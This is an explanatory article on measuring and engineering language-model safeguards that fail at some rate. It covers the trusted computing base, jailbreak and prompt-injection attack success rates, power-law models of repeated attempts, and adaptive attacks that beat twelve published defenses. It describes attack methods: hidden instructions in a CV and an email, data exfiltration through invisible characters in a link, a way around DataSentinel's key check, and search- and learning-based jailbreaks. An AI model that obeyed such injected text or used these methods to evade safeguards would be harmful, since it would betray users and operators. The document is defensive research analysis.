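# Security engineering for defenses that fail some of the time

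## What it means for a defense to fail at a rate

Security engineering is the practice of building systems that keep doing what their owners intend while other people try to make them do something else. Its practitioners have usually treated a defense as either correct or flawed and in need of a fix. If a login routine occasionally accepts a wrong password, for example, it has a bug that they need to find and remove.

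Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have brought another kind of defense into wide use. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests (refusal training), or may place a classifier, a second model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, between the model and its users. Both are safeguards, which are measures meant to stop or limit attacks on an AI system. They work most of the time, but their failures do not come from a faulty line of code that a programmer could correct, so engineers have to treat a safeguard as a part that fails at some rate. Encryption keys and fingerprint readers also fail with some probability, and people have built dependable systems on both, but language model safeguards have a different kind of failure rate that is harder to deal with.

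### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system consists of the parts that must behave correctly for the system to be secure. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, contrasted this small core with the much larger body of software and hardware that can misbehave without compromising security. Suppose a server fetches a digitally signed message from an untrusted machine. A short routine can check the signature, so the routine, the encryption and the keys belong to the TCB, while the storage and the network that carried the message do not. Lampson and colleagues used the term "fail-secure" to mean that a broken part outside the TCB may cause the system to deny access it should have granted, but must never cause it to grant access it should have denied.

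Engineers want the TCB to be small because people can read and test a small program, and sometimes prove it correct. The TCB usually centers on a reference monitor, which checks each request against a security policy and approves or rejects it. Engineers also want the TCB to be deterministic. The same request under the same policy should always get the same answer, so that test results remain valid after the test.

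Non-executable memory is a good example. In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a program more input than it has reserved space for, and the excess overwrites neighboring memory, including the address of the instruction the program will run next. In the classic attack, the input contained the attacker's own instructions, and the overwritten address pointed to them. Modern processors can mark a region of memory with a no-execute (NX) bit and will then not run anything stored there. Operating systems use these markings to enforce W⊕X ("write xor execute"), a rule that a region may be writable or executable but never both. The attacker's input is stored in writable memory, so the processor will not run it, whatever it contains.

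Attackers got around W⊕X by pointing the overwritten address at code already in the program, typically a function in the standard C library (libc), a technique called return-to-libc. The rule still held, because no processor ran instructions from a region marked as data. It did not cover the reuse of existing code. A designer can reason about a gap like that and add another mechanism to cover it, and the original guarantee still stands.

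### A language model in the trusted position

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that AI agents break with this pattern. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a web browser or an email search, until it finishes a user's task. If the designer relies on the model to decide which emails it may forward, or which text on a web page it should ignore, then the model acts as a reference monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues call the result a probabilistic TCB and compare it to memory protection that relies on a probabilistic NX bit. A monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time wrongly grants it the other 1%, and the attacker chooses what to ask and how often (the next section covers how quickly the attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts).

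Definitions of the trusted computing base (TCB) differ on whether a model would qualify. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines the TCB as all the mechanisms responsible for enforcing a security policy, which would include a model that has to refuse some requests. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the TCB as something the attacker cannot influence, and a model that reads the attacker's email does not meet that condition. Such a model can therefore be responsible for enforcing the policy while remaining open to the attacker's influence. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) responds by placing the model outside the TCB and having ordinary deterministic code check whatever it proposes to do, as a later section discusses. Some judgments, such as whether a document is sensitive, may still depend on a probabilistic classifier. The deterministic code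 can then guarantee that the system applies the classifier's verdict, but not that the verdict is right.

Randomness is the most visible difference between a model and an NX bit. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and normally draws each token at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a full answer the next time. Developers can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most likely token. Each exact prompt then has a fixed outcome, but an attacker can still get a different one by changing a few words. The failure rate becomes the share of different prompts that get through, rather than the share of repeated attempts with the same prompt.

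Models are also opaque. Engineers can formally verify some conventional components, but nobody can yet prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. Christodorescu and colleagues write that training a model never to do something gives a conditional, statistical guarantee, which holds with a probability that depends on the inputs and the surrounding context.

The most serious difference is probably that attackers can search for failures, whereas a worn mechanical part fails at random. A model converts text into points in a continuous space, and attackers can use optimization methods to search for an input that looks harmless but still produces a violation. A model that refuses correctly on 99% of a sample of requests may therefore fail more often against an attacker, who can choose requests unlike those in the sample.

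Christodorescu and colleagues consider building provable defenses on a probabilistic trusted computing base (TCB) challenging and "perhaps impossible". More fundamentally, they argue that provable security always starts from a stated assumption, such as a TCB that no attacker can tamper with or a mathematical problem that nobody can solve quickly, and that it is unclear what the assumption for AI agents could be. This is a fair objection to any claim of proof, but it does not settle whether a defense without a proof can be good enough, and much of the security that works in practice has never been proven.

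### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the success rate

One of the two kinds of attack on language models that recur throughout the field is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. The best-known early example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", in which users asked a chatbot to play a character with no rules. Security researcher Joseph Thacker listed it to SecurityWeek among "prolific real-world examples" of attacks on AI systems.

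In a prompt injection, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in content that a model processes for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterized queries, which prevent the database from treating the text as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and does not separate instructions from data.

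The consequences are more serious when the model has tools. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker sent a message containing a hidden prompt to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. When the user asked Copilot for something like a summary of the message, the hidden prompt caused it to look up private data, encode the data in invisible characters and place them inside an ordinary-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker.

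The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed for a stated attacker, defense and way of judging success. Christodorescu and colleagues report that Progent, a system of rules about which tools an agent may use and when, reduced the ASR from 41.2% to 2.2% in benchmark tests. The 2.2% applies only to the attacks and scoring in those tests, and someone who designs new attacks against Progent may succeed more or less often.

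An adaptive attacker knows the defense and changes the attack in response to it. *PACE* (2026), a proposal for controlling what tool-using agents can do, assumes an attacker who "adapts to each defense outcome". A defense that does well against existing attacks can do badly against such an attacker. DataSentinel, a detector of injected prompts, uses a known-answer check. It gives a second model a secret key to repeat along with the suspect content, and if the model doesn't return the key, the content has presumably taken it over. Christodorescu and colleagues note that DataSentinel was nearly perfect against existing attacks, but that it has a structural weakness because the key and the suspect content share the same context. An attacker who knows this can have the model return the key and also carry out the injected task.

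### Older defenses with odds of failure

A 128-bit encryption key can fail on the first guess, because an attacker might happen to pick the right one of the 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>). An attacker who tested a trillion keys a second for a year would have about one chance in 10<sup>19</sup> of finding it. People don't ordinarily call such a key probabilistic, because the chance of failure is too small to affect any decision.

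Shorter secrets need additional protection from the surrounding system. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the current edition of its digital identity guidelines, sets a minimum strength of 112 bits for the keys that generate one-time passcodes. NIST accepts as few as six digits for the codes that a service sends to a person's phone, but the service must limit failed attempts if the code has less than 64 bits. The general limit is 100 consecutive failures on an account, and issuing a new code does not reset the count. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and NIST chose the limit by weighing that kind of risk against the trouble of locking out legitimate users.

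Address-space randomization has had a more troubled history. Return-to-libc attacks require the attacker to know where the library is in memory, so operating systems began to load it at a random position. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) tested this defense on a 32-bit Linux machine with PaX, a set of security additions that provided both randomization and W⊕X. The library's position had 16 bits of randomness, or 65,536 possibilities. They added a buffer overflow to the Apache web server, modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle module, and sent the server one guess after another. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the connection, and Apache started a replacement with the same memory layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which revealed the position. The search should take 32,768 guesses on average. Over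 ten trials, it took an average of 216 seconds, ranging from 29 to 810.

Shacham and colleagues showed that picking a new layout after every crash only about doubles the attacker's work, which is the same gain as adding one bit of randomness. With *n* bits there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible layouts. An attacker who tries them in order against a fixed layout needs (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 1)/2 guesses on average, while one who faces a fresh layout each time needs 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Adding many bits helps far more. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available, and with 40 bits an average search at the speed of their experiment would take about 115 years.

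Unlike the failure rates of keys and address randomization, the error rate of biometric matching can't be calculated from first principles. A sensor never records a fingerprint or face exactly the same way twice, so the system accepts anything close enough to the stored record, and sometimes accepts the wrong person. NIST requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. The previous requirement was one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, which attributes the change partly to better technology. NIST also recommends that the system reject the right person less than 5% of the time. After five consecutive failures, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each new try, and after 50 it must disable biometric login. These limits rise to ten and 100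 if the system can detect fakes to NIST's standard.

### What made those odds usable

An engineer could plan around these figures when three conditions held. The defender knew the odds, either from the design or from a measurement that stayed stable. The attacker had no easy way to raise them. Something also limited the number of attempts, such as a lockout or, for a long key, the amount of computing a search would take. When one of the older defenses breaks, an engineer can usually identify which condition failed.

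An attacker who steals a key is certain to succeed without guessing, and the only effort needed is the theft itself. A faulty random number generator may draw keys from a much smaller set than the designer supposed, so that a guess is more likely to succeed than the defender thinks. NIST's rules guard against both problems with protected storage for keys and approved generators.

In the Apache experiment, the defender correctly understood that each possible position had a one in 65,536 chance of being right, but the server did not limit attempts. Shacham and colleagues doubted that a limit would be easy to add. A monitor that acts after ten crashes in a minute still allows nine, and at nine a minute the average search finishes in about two and a half days. Blocking the source of the guesses does little against an attacker who controls many thousands of hijacked computers. Shutting the server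 down after the first crash lets any attacker take the site offline. Address randomization can also fail because some software flaws leak a memory address to the attacker. Since PaX shifted the whole library region by a single random offset, one leaked address could reveal the rest. The attacker would then be certain to succeed on the first attempt, so a limit on attempts would not help.

The weak point of biometrics is that an attacker can raise the failure rate. NIST's limit of one in 10,000 applies to what the standards call a zero-effort impostor, a person who presents their own finger or face. For attackers who present a fake, NIST recommends that testing show an acceptance rate below 7%, a limit 700 times higher. NIST therefore requires a physical device alongside any biometric.

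A language model that has to refuse harmful requests does not meet any of these conditions by itself. Nobody sets its failure rate the way the designers of PaX set 16 bits. Developers can measure the rate, but the result holds only for the model version and the attacks they tested. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even a conventional security assessment covers only the components that the assessors examined, and that a change to the TCB requires a new assessment. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) states security as a game against an adversary, as cryptographers do, and applies this approach to agents whose permissions the system controls. That makes it clearer which probability to bound. Bounding it for a particular trained model still requires some basis, and cryptographers base their bounds on a problem they believe to be hard.

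Attackers can also raise the failure rate with little effort. Rewording a prompt takes a little typing, whereas making a fake fingerprint takes materials and a copy of the victim's print. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers have endless ways to reword them. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that simple prompting, without deep technical knowledge, has been enough to cause harmful actions in deployed systems.

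A company running a model can do more to limit attempts than to meet the other conditions, because it can count requests and ban accounts. But while a login service can recognize every wrong password, a failed jailbreak may look like an ordinary question, and the company can count only the attempts it recognizes. David C is somewhat more hopeful about prompt injection, on the grounds that attackers have to refine their work and that failed tool calls along the way may reveal them. Still, someone who plants instructions in emails or web pages doesn't need an account that anyone could ban. Attackers who can download the model can also practice on their own machines. NIST addresses a similar problem with stolen password files by requiring a form of storage that makes each guess computationally demanding to check. With a downloaded model, each guess takes the computation needed to run the model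 once.

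## How repeated attempts raise the chance of a break

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Suppose that each attempt on a safeguard succeeds with probability *p* and that no attempt affects the others. The safeguard holds against one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and against all of *k* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The attacker therefore breaks through at least once with probability

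1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

This probability is usually called ASR@k, the attack success rate at *k* attempts on the same target. The monitor in the previous section wrongly grants access 1% of the time, so its ASR@k is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99.99% after 1,000. An attacker needs about 69 attempts for a 50% chance of success. If the monitor's error rate were 0.1%, the attacker would need about 693, which a script can still make easily.

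The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same odds of success, but both assumptions can fail. For example, if a model always picks the most likely token, sending it the same prompt again achieves nothing. Attackers may also learn from their failures, and defenders may detect attackers and stop them, as later sections discuss. Even without learning or detection, the formula can be badly wrong because some targets are harder to break than others.

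### Unequal targets

The security firm Gray Swan measured how often prompt injections got past Claude Opus 4.5, a model the AI company Anthropic released in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts, slightly above the measured rate, and 99% with 100, far above it.

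An average attack success rate of 5% can describe very different sets of scenarios (test cases with their own task and attack goal). In a set of 100, every scenario might break on 5% of attempts, or five might break every time and the other 95 never. A hundred attempts per scenario would break about 99 scenarios in the first case and only five in the second. Most real sets are somewhere in between. Early attempts break the weak scenarios, and those that remain have a chance of breaking well below the original average.

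For a given average, unequal odds can only lower ASR@k. A defender who knows only the single-attempt rate can therefore use the formula as a worst case, as long as the attacker doesn't learn between attempts.

Later tests show the same unevenness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report published with the model, describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, each scenario would have had about four chances in a billion of withstanding all 200 attempts, yet nine of the 40 did. (Anthropic's safeguards pass requests that look related to hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered most of the requests in this test.) In another test, Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen in 14 scenarios. Five of 2,800 attempts succeeded,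 all in the same scenario. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, five successes would all fall in one scenario about once in 38,000 tests.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. It would have been nearly 100% if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success.

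### A model of unequal odds

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a model called SABER that predicts the success rate over many attempts from a much smaller test. They assume that each harmful request in a test set has its own fixed probability θ of succeeding on any attempt, that attempts on the same request are independent, and that θ follows a Beta distribution across the set.

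The Beta distribution is a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1. Two parameters, α and β, set the curve's shape, and the average is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the curve rises steeply as it approaches 0 on the horizontal axis, which fits a set where many requests almost never succeed.

A request with probability θ survives *k* attempts with probability (1 − θ)<sup>*k*</sup>. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the expected share of requests that remain unbroken:

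1 − ASR@k = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + *k*) / Γ(α + β + *k*)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. As *k* grows, the second bracket approaches *k*<sup>−α</sup>. The first bracket doesn't depend on *k*, so it can be written as a constant *C*, and the result is a power law:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − *C* × *k*<sup>−α</sup>

After *k* attempts, most unbroken requests have θ below about 1/*k*, since easier ones have probably broken by then. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with θ that low is roughly proportional to *k*<sup>−α</sup>.

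Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by 10<sup>α</sup>. If α is 1, a tenth of the unbroken requests survive the increase. If α is 0.25, 56% of them do. A larger α therefore means that risk rises faster with more attempts. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

The power law was known before this explanation. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by Hughes, Price and colleagues, proposed an attack that randomly changes the letters and capitalization of a prompt and keeps sampling until one version works. According to Feng and colleagues, the 2024 work found that −log(ASR@k) was close to *a* × *k*<sup>−*b*</sup> for many models, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The slope varied from case to case, and nobody could predict it. When ASR@k is close to 1, −log(ASR@k) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR@k, so the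 two laws agree, with *b* equal to α. The newer work attributes the slope to how many very resistant requests the set contains.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To estimate α, Feng and colleagues attack each request *n* times, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. A simpler method would treat each request's observed success rate as its true probability and apply the equal-odds formula to each request. This method is seriously flawed when *n* is small, because it gives a request that survives all *n* attempts a probability of zero and so predicts that the request will never break.

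The version of SABER that usually did best is the anchored estimator. It starts from the measured success rate at *n* attempts and uses α only to extend it. Dividing the power law at *k* attempts by the same law at *n* cancels the constant *C*, leaving

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (*n*/*k*)<sup>α</sup>

Feng and colleagues tested the anchored estimator on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They used all 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two target models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two programs for judging success. With 100 attempts per request, the estimator predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simpler method was off by 12.04 points on average and never overestimated the rate. In one combination, the true rate was 75.2%, the anchored estimate was 74.3% and the simpler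 method gave 63.4%.

The anchored estimates were also too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by as much as six points. Most of these errors were small, but a defender would prefer estimates that are too high.

These results cover attempts up to ten times the measured number, on two fairly small models. The fitted α may also change with the attack, model, judge or set of requests. The judge matters especially at large *k*. With the random-letter attack on Llama, the success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other. A judge that wrongly records a success on only 0.1% of attempts would, over 1,000 attempts, count 63% of the requests that never broke as broken.

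### What the Opus 4.5 figures would imply

The same arithmetic gives a rough extrapolation for Opus 4.5. Between ten and 100 attempts, the unbroken share fell from 66.4% to 37%, a factor of 0.557. Setting 10<sup>−α</sup> equal to 0.557 gives an α of about 0.25. Another tenfold increase in attempts would leave 37% × 0.557, or about 21%, unbroken, so the success rate at 1,000 attempts would be roughly 79%. A 95% success rate would take more than a quarter of a million attempts.

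This calculation is only an illustration because it uses two published averages, whereas Feng and colleagues fit α to the counts for each request. The Beta distribution also fits the Opus 4.5 figures poorly. When matched to the rates at one and ten attempts, it predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, but the reported rate is 63%. More of the scenarios are probably very resistant than the distribution predicts.

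A given attack may never break some targets. Feng and colleagues describe an extension of SABER for this case, in which a fixed share of requests has a θ of exactly zero and the success rate levels off below 100%. A crude version, which assumes that 39% of scenarios never break and that each of the others breaks on 7.7% of attempts, fits Opus 4.5 surprisingly well. The table compares this version with the other two calculations.

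| Attempts per scenario | Reported | Equal odds | Power law fitted at 10 and 100 | 39% never break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | does not apply | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% | 61% |
| 1,000 | not reported | over 99.9% | 79% | 61% |

The power law and the ceiling give nearly the same figure at 100 attempts but differ by 18 points at 1,000. If the ceiling is right, an attacker who has failed 100 times on a scenario gains almost nothing by continuing with the same attack, whereas under the power law further attempts still help, but less and less. Three averages aren't enough to tell which is right, but counts for each scenario or a longer test would help.

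### Why two attacks can change places

An attack that succeeds less often on a single attempt may be more dangerous when the attacker can try many times. Suppose that one attack always breaks 30% of requests and never breaks the rest, while another has an independent 5% chance of breaking any request on each attempt. The first is six times as successful on one attempt, but repeating it never raises its success rate above 30%. The second attack's chance of having succeeded at least once passes 30% at the seventh attempt and reaches 99% by the hundredth.

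Feng and colleagues observed this on GPT-4.1-mini. On a single attempt, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings of text that weaken a target's refusals, did better than random changes to letters. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they had broken 92.6% of requests, against 75.2% for ADV-LLM. In the Beta distribution, the single-attempt rate is the average, α/(α + β), while α alone sets how fast the unbroken share shrinks later. An attack with a lower average can therefore overtake another if its α is higher.

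Which of two defended models is more robust can also depend on whether a company cares about the average attempt or about a persistent attacker. Gray Swan ran a stronger automated attacker on the 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts each. It succeeded on 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and on 40.30% against Claude Sonnet 5 with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. But it broke all 40 scenarios at least once with Sonnet 5 and only 38 with Fable 5.1, though that difference is small.

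### Recent figures at several attempt counts

Gray Swan's current prompt injection benchmark has 37 scenarios and draws on 1,804 attacks from public contests, chosen because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports the following success rates for its own models, along with rates at 15 attempts for other models.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
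| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google), the strongest rival | not given | not given | 9.2% |
| Most other rivals | not given | not given | 24% to 53% |

Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model in this line, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on November 9. Fable 5.1's rates are much lower than those of Opus 4.5 a year earlier, but the set of attacks has changed, so the difference doesn't measure progress directly.

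The comparison with rivals also has limits. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their protections against prompt injection, but with the general classifiers that can pass a request to an older model. It tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may add protections. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the contests, because contestants had tailored their attacks to those models.

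Fable 5.1's figures fit the equal-odds formula almost perfectly. Five of about 7,100 test runs ended in a break, a rate of 0.07%, from which the formula gives 0.7% at ten attempts and 1.0% at 15. The fit is little evidence that the scenarios were equally vulnerable, because with so few breaks, *k* attempts are about *k* times as likely to succeed as one under almost any distribution of vulnerability across scenarios. If all five breaks had come from a single scenario, the rate at 15 attempts would still have been about 0.9%. Fable 5 failed more often, and its results begin to show the effect of unequal scenarios. The formula predicts about 8.6% at 15 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 6.5%.

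For attacks like those in the benchmark, the formula gives a worst-case chance of about 7% that at least one of 100 attempts breaks Fable 5.1. This treats the measured rate of 0.07% as exact, but a rate based on five breaks is quite uncertain (a later section covers confidence intervals).

### Many attempts or many targets

These figures all describe repeated attempts on one target, but many attackers don't care which target they break. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues work out the case in which each attempt goes to a newly chosen request. The chance of at least one success then follows the equal-odds formula, with *p* equal to the average, because the attacker no longer makes most attempts on targets that have already resisted earlier ones.

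With the Opus 4.5 figures, an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one scenario has a 63% chance of success. An attacker who makes one attempt on each of 100 scenarios has about a 99% chance of breaking at least one, and breaks between four and five on average. Limits on attempts per target therefore do little against an attacker who spreads attempts across many targets. Someone who makes one guess at a six-digit code on each of a million accounts stays far below NIST's limit of 100 failures per account, but still has a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

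That calculation assumes the outcomes are independent, which may be false when the attacker sends the same attack to everyone. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions that goes to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarizes it. The agents run the same model and read the same text, so if the email works on one, it will probably work on many others.

Suppose an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 agents, and it has a 4.7% chance of working on any one of them. On average it compromises 47 agents, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker is almost certain to compromise some agents, usually between 34 and 60. If the email works on either all the agents or none, the attacker has a 4.7% chance of compromising all 1,000 and a 95.3% chance of compromising none. Correlation therefore lowers the chance that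 any agent is compromised but raises the chance that a very large number are. Actual outcomes should fall between these extremes, because the model's output is partly random and users have different inboxes and ask for different things.

In the fully correlated case, an attacker gains a better chance of getting in by writing different emails, not by sending more copies of the same one. With 20 versions, each with an independent 4.7% chance of working, the attacker has about a 62% chance that at least one works, and any version that works compromises all the agents. The number of attempts *k* is the number of different attacks, and the number of inboxes determines how much damage a successful attack does. A company that counts each message as a separate attempt would record 20,000 attempts and could badly misjudge both the chance of a break and the resulting damage.

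## Why the failure rate depends on the attacker

The calculations so far held the attacker fixed and varied the number of attempts. A different attacker with the same number of attempts can get a very different result, so an ASR describes a particular combination of attacker, defense and attack budget. A developer who reports only that a defense "has an ASR of 2%" has left out the attacker and the attack budget.

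### The worst attacker in a class

Many published tests are static evaluations, which run a fixed collection of known attacks against a defense and report the average. If *s*(*x*, *D*) is the chance that attack *x* succeeds against defense *D*, a collection of *n* attacks gives

average = [*s*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *D*) + … + *s*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>, *D*)] / *n*

A security claim concerns whichever attacker does best. It names a class of attackers 𝒜 and a budget *B*, and states that no attacker in the class succeeds more often than some limit ε:

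max<sub>*A* ∈ 𝒜</sub> ASR(*A*, *D*, *B*) ≤ ε

Suppose one attack in a collection of 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds out which one works will succeed every time. The highest success rate an attacker can achieve also depends on attacks that nobody has collected yet, including strategies that base each new attempt on the results of earlier ones.

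Nobody can compute this maximum for a language model. Testers try only some of the attackers in the class, so the highest failure rate they find is a lower bound on the maximum. Testing can therefore show that a claimed limit on the failure rate is too low, but it can't confirm the limit, because an untested attacker might do better.

The class also needs a boundary, which is hard to draw for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, compare these models with the image classifiers that researchers studied earlier. Attackers of those classifiers could typically change each pixel only up to a small fixed limit, and automated methods searched for the worst image within that limit better than people could. Researchers nearly always let attackers of language models use any input. Text is harder to search than pixel values,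 and whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of judgment. Rando and colleagues also note that people working by hand still found stronger attacks than automated methods.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who adapted to them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

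All of these attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each comes to the goal, selects the most promising and updates the method before the next round. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- Gradient-based attackers use the target model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to the text would help. The researchers found these unreliable for text and used them against only one defense.
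- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for inputs that score well.
- Search has a language model revise earlier inputs from a varied pool of the best ones.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defenses add instructions to the model's prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks such as handling email and booking travel. Search-based attacks succeeded in at least 95% of test cases on three of the four underlying models. The third defense, RPO, adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks. Attacks using reinforcement learning got past it on 98% of harmful requests.

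Another three defenses train the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's static attacks, but attacks found by search succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded on every harmful request against Circuit Breakers and in every case the researchers tried against StruQ. Training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect them against new ones. Generating fresh attacks throughout training did help, at least against attacks of the same kind.

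Four defenses are filters that screen text for injected instructions. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a company could hide in practice.

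The last two defenses depend on a secret. DataSentinel, the detector described in the first section, failed in every case, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defense. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any tool call from the first run. On one model, search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

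The table gives AgentDojo results for two underlying models. The static attack is a single template that comes with AgentDojo, and the search attack could make up to 800 queries per test case.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
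| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so it could not show whether any defense helped. The search results suggest that Spotlighting and PIGuard helped considerably on that model and that PromptGuard made no difference.

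At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and search attempted, while search succeeded in 69% of them. The contestants did not know which defenses they faced. Most of their submissions failed, and fewer than 1% worked against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, so an average over submissions would have made that scenario look fairly safe.

Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand, because an attacker that searches for high scores will also find mistakes in the scoring. In one run, the attacking model earned a high score just by repeating a string many times, and language models tend to copy repeated strings anyway. The results don't cover designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text (discussed in a later section). The researchers left these out because the attacks could not have worked in most of the scenarios.

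### Learning from failed attempts

The AgentDojo table compares one fixed attack with up to 800 queries, so some of the gap may come from the number of tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated the effect of learning from that of repetition. They gave attacking models up to 15 attempts per run, and the target started each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. Attackers that could see their own earlier attempts and the target's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, compared with none of 36 for attackers that could not see them. The experiment covered only three scenarios, but a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

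The equal-odds formula gives a worst case only for attackers who don't learn from earlier attempts. A measured ASR@k also depends on what the attacker could see between attempts.

In their main test, Jain and colleagues used three models as both attackers and targets in 21 scenarios, with five runs for each combination. They counted a run as a success if any of up to 15 attempts worked.

| Target | First attempt only | 15 attempts, average of three attackers | 15 attempts, best attacker | 15 attempts, best attacker for each scenario |
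|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% | 15.2% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 22.9% | 35% |

A test that stopped after the first attempt would have found almost nothing. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best of three results from five runs each partly favors lucky results. No single attacker was best in every scenario. GPT-5.4 was the weakest attacker overall, but in a scenario where the target plays a merchant in a game, it beat Gemini in all five runs, while Opus, the strongest attacker overall, failed in all five.

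The true maximum is probably even higher, because success rates were still rising at the 15th attempt and the attacking models sometimes refuse to write an attack.

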